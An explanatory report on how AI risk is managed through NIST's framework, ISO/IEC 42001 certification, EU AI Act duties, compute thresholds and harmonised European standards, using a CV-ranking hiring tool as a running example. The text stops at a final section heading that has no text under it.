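# How AI Risk Is Managed Today: Technical Standards, Regulation, Self-Regulation and Market Pressure

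## What is AI risk management, and who can impose it on a developer?

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could do, estimating how likely and severe that harm is, reducing it, and watching for anything the first estimate missed. It applies to software that ranks job applicants or scores loans, and also to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used most of these methods for decades. Who can require an AI company to use them is less settled. Governments, standards bodies, customers, insurers and the companies themselves have some say, but their powers differ greatly.

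*Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, combines the same two quantities. A frequent, mild harm can therefore be as great a risk as a rare catastrophe, though neither definition specifies how to weigh one against the other. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, which it calls "risk tolerance", within legal limits.

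### The risk management cycle

Standards and laws describe roughly the same risk management cycle under different names. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, then monitoring and reporting. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides similar work into govern, map, measure and manage functions. The EU AI Act makes the cycle compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in a listed sensitive area or in the safety parts of regulated products. Hiring is one of the listed areas, but the duties for hiring tools start only on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

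The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a typical hiring tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and gives recruiters a shortlist, such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may override the list, but it is a primary input to their decision.

The company that builds such a tool starts by identifying whom it could harm and how. The Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities low. Past hiring data makes this quite likely, because a tool trained on an employer's old decisions can learn the preferences behind them. The company also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top five without opening their files.

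Analysis quantifies these risks. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's rule on risk management, the company must test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has fixed in advance. For example, it could give the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender, after deciding how large a gap in ranking it will tolerate. The threshold has to come first because a company that had already seen the result could always choose a threshold that the result meets.

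Treatment means reducing the risk, and Article 9 also sets the order of steps for doing this. The company should first remove the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot remove, then inform users and, where appropriate, train them. For the hiring tool, this might mean deleting data that reveals a disability, then making recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications, then warning them in the manual about jobs for which the tool performs badly. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is acceptable. Article 9 does not assign this decision to an outside body, so the company makes it first.

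Monitoring continues after the sale, because applicants and jobs change and real use reveals problems that laboratory tests missed. Finally, somebody has to be responsible and have the authority to stop the product, because otherwise nobody has to act on what the earlier steps find. NIST's framework calls for senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk, and for an early "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

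Frontier developers follow the same cycle with less experience to draw on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies under four headings (identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, governance) that match the steps above. They point out that older industries learned safety from their accidents. A frontier developer has to plan for abilities that no model has yet shown, and some possible harms, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, may be too severe to leave a chance to learn from them.

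### Developers and deployers, uses and models

In the hiring example, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. EU law calls the developer a "provider", which it defines as whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

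NIST observes that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not realise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. The law therefore gives each its own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the developer's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the developer and the authorities. Usually only the developer can repair the tool, or the developer's supplier if the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model.

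Rules also differ in what they cover. Some cover particular uses, so whether they apply depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission treats software that ranks candidates for a recruiter as high-risk, leaves out software that helps a candidate tailor her own CV, and exempts software that only schedules interviews. All three could use the same language model.

A rule about a model applies however people later use it. Such rules address dangers that come more from what a model can do than from what it is used for. In the EU they centre on "systemic risk", large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Defining which models a rule covers is difficult. In its guidelines for general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) concluded that it was not feasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Like several US states,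 the EU instead counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. For large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

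C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text from which it learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

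Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens thus takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while training one with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24. The larger model exceeds both the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the main US state laws, and the smaller model exceeds neither.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation. In one of the European Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used more than 10^25.

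The measure appeals to legislators mainly because it is convenient. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number. Developers can estimate that number before training ends, since they have to reserve the chips in advance, so regulators can learn of a model before anyone can test it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a threshold also spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

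But the compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A model that only transcribes speech can take a lot of compute to train without being general-purpose. Critics worry more about the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, and this can happen in several ways.

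One is ordinary progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold misses more models of that ability over time. The threshold also catches more models it wasn't meant to, because as companies buy more chips, models well behind the frontier start to cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold in the following months.

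Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", can also keep a model under a compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate any non-public training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. If the larger model above writes 10^12 of the smaller model's 10^13 training tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the student's total to 8 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold, because the total excludes the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent.

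The last weakness concerns compute used after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so it can change a model's behaviour while barely increasing the total. Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, is not counted when customers run the finished model, although a model often does better if it reasons for longer or if a program picks the best of its many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to inference.

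*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a partial fix, which is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But customers decide how long to run a model, often after its release, so a developer could not report this figure in advance, and the main reason for counting compute was to get early warning. EU law has a cruder fix, which lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

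### Four sources of pressure

NIST acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself give an organisation the incentive to manage risk well. That incentive has to come from elsewhere, and the mechanisms that might provide it fall into four groups.

Technical standards come from expert committees at bodies such as ISO and from agencies such as NIST. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets some of these standards, but nobody checks whether a company follows NIST's framework. A company that breaches a standard can at most lose its certificate, unless a contract or a law gives the standard more force.

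Legislatures make law, and regulators and courts enforce it. The Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require a recall. Since August 2026 it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies' own promises are mainly their safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes its framework and can change it, and its own staff and interested outsiders do most of the checking. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for the role of internal audit. A company that breaks a promise mainly damages its reputation, although California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

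In markets, customers, investors, insurers and employees each set their own terms. A bank may refuse to buy a hiring tool without evidence that it was tested for bias, and an insurer may charge more or decline to cover AI. Each group checks as much as its access and patience allow, and a developer that doesn't meet its terms loses a sale, a policy or a member of staff.

These groups depend on one another. EU law presumes that a company meets its legal duties if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. California's fine enforces a document that the developer wrote. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, finds that the strictest US state proposals failed, while milder ones that mirror industry practice became law.

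### When a rule constrains a developer

A rule or pressure constrains a developer only if it changes what the developer does or when the developer does it. So if a law requires what companies already do, full compliance is poor evidence that the law works.

Such a change can show up in a developer's documents, its internal practice or its releases. Documents are the easiest to observe, as when the maker of the hiring tool publishes a policy against discrimination or a frontier developer publishes a safety framework. They are also easy to produce, and Stelling and colleagues, who graded companies' written commitments, caution that these may not reflect actual practice. Internal practice is harder to change and much harder to see from outside. It includes whether engineers run the bias test on every new version, and whether the person who reads the results can hold the version back. The most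 costly change is to the release itself, when a developer delays a product, restricts who can use it, removes a feature or withdraws it. Outsiders can see a release but often not the reasons for it, so a delay for safety can look just like a delay for unfinished engineering.

At every level, we still have to ask whether the change would have happened anyway. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool introduces its bias test in 2027, just before the EU duties begin. If its largest customer had demanded the test two years earlier, the change is mostly due to market pressure. The law is more likely to be the cause if the company had opposed the requirement, or if it runs the test only on the version it sells in Europe. Even a law that copies current practice can have an effect later, by stopping companies from abandoning the practice once it becomes expensive. A law could well have this effect on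 safety frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

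## What do ISO and NIST ask for, and what does a certificate prove?

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how safe its product must be. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same material, but nobody issues official certificates for it.

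### How countries agree on a standard

ISO shares its work on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so their joint standards carry both names. Both organisations' members are national standards bodies, such as Standards Australia. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared the text of 42001, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The national bodies nominate experts to write the drafts, and many of these experts work for companies that will later use the standard.

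The drafts then go back to the national bodies for comment and finally a vote. ISO works by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial point. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the organisations' procedural rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. Abstentions don't count. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, eight votes against will block a draft that 22 countries support.

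A text that gets through this process has to suit countries with different laws and companies with very different products. That probably helps explain why 42001 specifies the steps of risk management in some detail but leaves most of the substance to the user. Its use is voluntary because ISO and the IEC are not governments and cannot require it. A law or contract can still require it, and some buyers now demand a certificate.

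### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

Clauses 1 to 3 of the standard cover preliminaries such as definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clauses 4 to 10 have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company already certified to either can extend its existing system. The maker of the hiring tool from the previous section can serve as an example.

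Under Clause 4, on context and scope, the company identifies its role (here, developer), the people with a stake in its AI, and the laws that apply. It then decides and documents which of its activities the management system will cover. It may choose one division, in which case ISO/IEC treat that division as "the organization" and its managers as top management. A company with five AI products could therefore seek certification for the hiring tool alone.

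Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and give someone the authority to make sure the management system meets the standard. The policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving the management system.

Clause 6 covers planning and contains most of what is specific to AI. The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. For the hiring tool, it might tolerate a difference of two percentage points in how often men and women with matching CVs reach the shortlist. The company then estimates the consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for societies, as well as the risk's likelihood where applicable, and compares the results with its criteria. The method must give comparable results when the assessment is repeated.

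Risk is defined more broadly here than in the EU AI Act, which covers only harm. ISO/IEC define it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and the company has to look for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. Harm to an outsider might not count as a risk to those objectives, so the clause also requires an assessment of how the AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. This impact assessment covers a rejected applicant even if she never complains and costs the company nothing.

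The company next chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't forgotten anything. The list covers nine areas, including data, transparency, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. The company can leave out any control if it can justify doing so, and it records its choices in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. ISO/IEC concede in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

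Clause 7 covers support, such as staff competence and record-keeping, and clause 8 requires the company to carry out the assessments and treatments it planned. Clause 9 requires it to check the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management. According to ISMS.online, internal auditors must check that the system works in practice as well as that the documents exist. The auditors can be the company's own staff. If they find that engineers shipped a version without the bias test, clause 10 requires the company to correct the failure and remove its cause. Clause 10 also requires the company to continually improve the system.

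Every step depends on criteria that the company sets. A competitor that tolerated a ten-point difference between men and women could satisfy the same clauses if it had set that criterion through a documented process, tested against it and had a manager accept the result. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of 42001 with the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Where anti-discrimination law forbids a ten-point gap, the company has to take that law into account, but the limit comes from the law rather than from the standard.

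### The companion standards

Three other standards add detail to parts of 42001. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives guidance on applying ISO's general risk management standard to AI. It deals with features that ordinary software mostly lacks. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, lists learning from data and autonomous decision-making among them. A company can follow the guidance without seeking a certificate.

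ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to carry out the impact assessment for an individual system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations can get outside certification for 42001, which covers all the AI work within their scope, but not for 42005, which is a method. So an auditor who certifies the hiring company checks that it has an impact assessment process and uses it, but does not certify the assessment's conclusion that the tool treats applicants acceptably.

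ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is a standard for certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It is meant to make certifiers competent and consistent, since an auditor who knows only factory quality systems may not recognise a poor test of a language model.

### The NIST framework

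In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce its framework, and the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes 18 months of drafting with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Organisations can adopt as much of the framework as they like.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) explains that, of the four functions, govern applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while map, measure and manage apply to particular systems. The hiring company would govern by writing its policies and deciding who is responsible for the tool. It would map by recording the tool's purpose, its users and the people it could hurt. Measuring covers the bias tests, and the framework recommends involving people who did not build the system. Managing means ranking the risks, acting on the worst and having a way to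 switch the tool off. NIST also lists the qualities an organisation should look for in a system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness with harmful bias managed, but sets no minimum score for any of them.

*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories across the functions. Most subcategories describe an outcome in a sentence, for example that the organisation has documented the system's intended purpose. An accompanying playbook suggests ways to achieve these outcomes.

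In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It covers 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, confident false statements (which NIST calls "confabulation") and leaks of personal data. It suggests just over 200 actions to address them. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, an organisation picks the actions that suit its "goals and priorities". A developer could therefore take none of the suggested actions on biological weapons and still describe itself as using the profile.

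The framework is now under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that a company that used the framework to manage those risks may have to find its own replacement for the missing parts. The instruction mentions only the main framework, though the generative AI profile also covers environmental impacts and information integrity.

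In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. It has also started on another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and published a concept note for it in April 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that a September order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By the end of that month NIST listed its AI Risk Management Framework, still under its old name, on a 2017 topic page now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

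### From accreditation body to certificate

Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard points out that 42001 contains the requirements, while other organizations handle certification. A company can declare that it conforms, but if it wants outsiders to believe this, it hires a certification body, usually a private auditing firm. An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a certificate issued in one country is recognized in others.

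The first audit normally has two stages. Auditors first review the documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. If they find a serious failure, the company must correct it before it gets the certificate. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* says certificates typically last three years, with yearly audits in between. A company that fails a later audit has its certificate suspended or loses it.

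Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names the certifier as Schellman Compliance, a US firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. ISO/IEC 42006 was published six months later, so the certifier could not yet work from the finished AI-specific rules.

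The certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system, within the boundaries set by its scope statement. Anthropic lists the certificate alongside others for information security on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies build on its models. It describes its consumer products on a separate page. This separation doesn't establish whether the consumer products are covered, which depends on the scope statement. Anthropic directs customers who want the certificate to its online trust portal.

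Even the widest possible scope would not cover the models' abilities. The 42001 standard does not specify which dangerous abilities a developer should test for, what result should stop a release, or how well to protect a model from theft. Suppose a developer finds its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The standard requires the developer to assess this risk, treat it and have a designated manager accept what remains. Even if the manager accepts a large remaining risk, the process conforms, unless the decision breaks the company's own criteria or a law it has undertaken to meet. Anthropic does publish limits of this kind, but in a safety framework it wrote itself.

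A three-year certificate issued in January 2025 would run until January 2028, long enough for a frontier developer to replace its models several times. The yearly audits check that the process still operates, but the auditors have no duty to examine each new model before its release.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that a certificate attests to a documented and audited process, and "does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair". *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes adding technical checks to ISO 42001 for AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis, agrees. It notes that the standard prescribes no architecture for these machines and assigns no security levels to their parts.

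### Evidence from older standards

Certification can still be useful, because a company with a regular process may well find problems that a careless one misses. But accredited certification to 42001 began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, calls the evidence on adoption "thin". The best evidence on whether certified firms behave differently comes from older standards with nearly the same structure.

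*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors among them grew faster in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek the certificate.

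ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is a closer comparison because it concerns harm to outsiders and sets no emission limits of its own. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) covers more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for each facility's past emissions, compliance record and decision to seek certification. This is fairly good evidence that a process standard can change results. However, every facility also faced legal emission limits and inspectors who could enforce them, so the study can't show what certification would have done alone.

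Other studies found that some certified organisations had adopted the paperwork without the practice. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the adoption was ceremonial, with procedures that existed mainly to satisfy auditors and were only loosely connected with daily work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates and found that they put the standard into practice more fully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failure. All the firms surveyed were certified, so a buyer could not tell from the certificate alone which ones had put the standard fully into practice.

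Part of the trouble may be that companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this arrangement with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants polluted less in response.

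The Gujarat audits covered emissions, not management systems, and accreditation bodies give certifiers some of the supervision that the Gujarat auditors lacked. But certifiers of 42001 depend on their clients for income, as those auditors did. The checks that worked in Gujarat relied on a second reading from the same chimney. An auditor of an AI management system mostly reads a company's account of its own decisions, and there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is.

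### Groundwork for stricter rules

Defenders of management standards can accept most of this and reply that stricter rules need shared definitions and records. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on a risk that companies define or measure differently, or never write down. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the common vocabulary set out in ISO/IEC 22989. It also requires companies to keep records that a regulator could later demand. Standards Australia lists the usual ones, including risk and impact assessments, evidence of staff competence and event logs. A company used to yearly audits has someone who knows where these records are and has the authority to explain them.

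*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supports a modest version of this argument. It predicts that a company with a 42001 system will already have done much of the work that the EU's rules require. The pollution study also fits, because certification accompanied improvement there under an enforceable law. It is less clear that regulation depends on this groundwork. Legislators can require tests or records without waiting for companies to adopt a voluntary standard, and a company might cite its certificate as a reason not to regulate it further.

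The argument therefore depends on someone adding the limits. European standards bodies adopted ISO 42001 in 2026, and the Slovenian standards institute, SIST, lists it as a European standard in *Information technology* (2026). But a company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That presumption will depend on separate standards that European committees are writing.

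## How do European technical standards become a way to comply with the law?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but it gives few technical details. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write standards that supply them. These standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission first cited an AI standard in October 2026.

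### The Act's tiers and duties

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline, explains. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the bans to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This covers both systems built to generate such material and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating it.

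High-risk systems come next and are subject to most of the requirements. Some lower-risk systems only have to meet disclosure requirements. For example, users must be told that a chatbot is a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters. General-purpose models have separate rules.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act covers uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside check of the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed "safety component" to AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient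 doesn't count.

The main duties are in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. The table pairs each with the European standards on the same subject. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed these standards in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Article | What the developer must do | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, reduce and monitor risks throughout the system's life | prEN 18228 |
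| 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the sale | No separate standard |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limits | prEN 18229-2 |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | prEN 18229-3 |
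| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity), prEN 18281 (accuracy in computer vision) |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286 |

A developer that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A hiring software company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000, while one with €2 billion could pay €60 million. Banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Authorities can also take a system off the market, which could cost a company with only one product more than the fine.

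### From a request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment.

A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

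The draft then goes to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. The committee revises the draft and normally puts it to a formal vote of the national members.

The European Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act, using a checklist it described in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

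If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this route. It went to public enquiry in October 2025, and formal approval ended on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission has since cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applies from 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. The catalogue entry's "Not Harmonized" label reflects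 the standard's status in June, before the citation. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority must show that the company does not meet the law. A company that uses its own method must prove compliance itself. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to them. A company that follows EN 18286, for example, still has to show separately that its hiring tool doesn't discriminate.

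In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system. EN 18286 mainly supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns the company, but the Commission still treats Article 17 as a duty that a harmonised standard can cover.

It considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but decided against it, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims. ISO/IEC 42001 serves an organisation's own objectives, while the enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft therefore covers matters such as reporting serious incidents to authorities. An annex maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its work.

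### What the draft risk standard asks of a developer

The other central document, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation.

It requires the developer to adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable and to set objective criteria. The developer then traces how a hazard could lead, through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation, to harm. For a tool that ranks CVs, the hazard might be training data from an employer that rarely hired women. The risk scenario is that the model learns to rank women lower. The hazardous situation arises when a recruiter relies on the ranking, and the harm is that a qualified woman is not offered an interview.

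The developer takes each such chain through the usual risk management cycle, with tests under real-world conditions if necessary. It then judges each remaining risk and, separately, the overall remaining risk. A tool's risks for gender, age and disability could each be acceptable while its overall risk is not, because many applicants face two or three of these disadvantages together. The developer keeps the results in a risk management file and updates them with information collected after the sale.

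Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft sets no acceptable level of risk. But it requires the developer to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which gives an authority a basis for comparison. If similar tools keep the gap between men and women to two percentage points, a developer would probably struggle to defend a gap of ten. Still, the Commission's checklist calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the draft leaves developers considerable room to set their own limits. The Commission will have to decide whether the draft's rules for setting those limits are strict enough.

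### A CV-screening tool from classification to CE marking

A company that wants to sell the CV-ranking tool in the EU after the duties begin would first classify it. Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A developer can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the developer must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't extend to systems that profile people. Ranking candidates from their CVs is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

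The company then sets up its quality management system, for which it can follow EN 18286. It also manages the risks, checks the training data, builds in logging and human oversight, and writes the technical documentation and the instructions for employers. If the Commission has not yet cited a standard, the company can work from the drafts or choose its own methods, but neither gives it the presumption of conformity.

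The company then carries out a conformity assessment. For hiring tools this is a self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", and no outsider has to approve the result. The company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

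The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the hiring tool in the EU database and adds the CE marking, in digital form if it sells the tool online. The same mark appears on toys and phone chargers. On the hiring tool, it means that the company declares the product lawful, not that a government has approved it. The company must keep its documents for ten years and repeat the assessment if it substantially changes the tool, for example by adding a score for recorded interviews.

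Among the Annex III areas, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised. A developer of permitted software that identifies people by their faces may do its own assessment if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. Applying a cited standard can therefore spare the developer an outside assessment as well as the burden of proving compliance.

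AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product law, which for many medical devices involves a notified body. The 2026 amendment clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't automatically trigger an outside check. If the product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they may still do so.

### Why the duties start late

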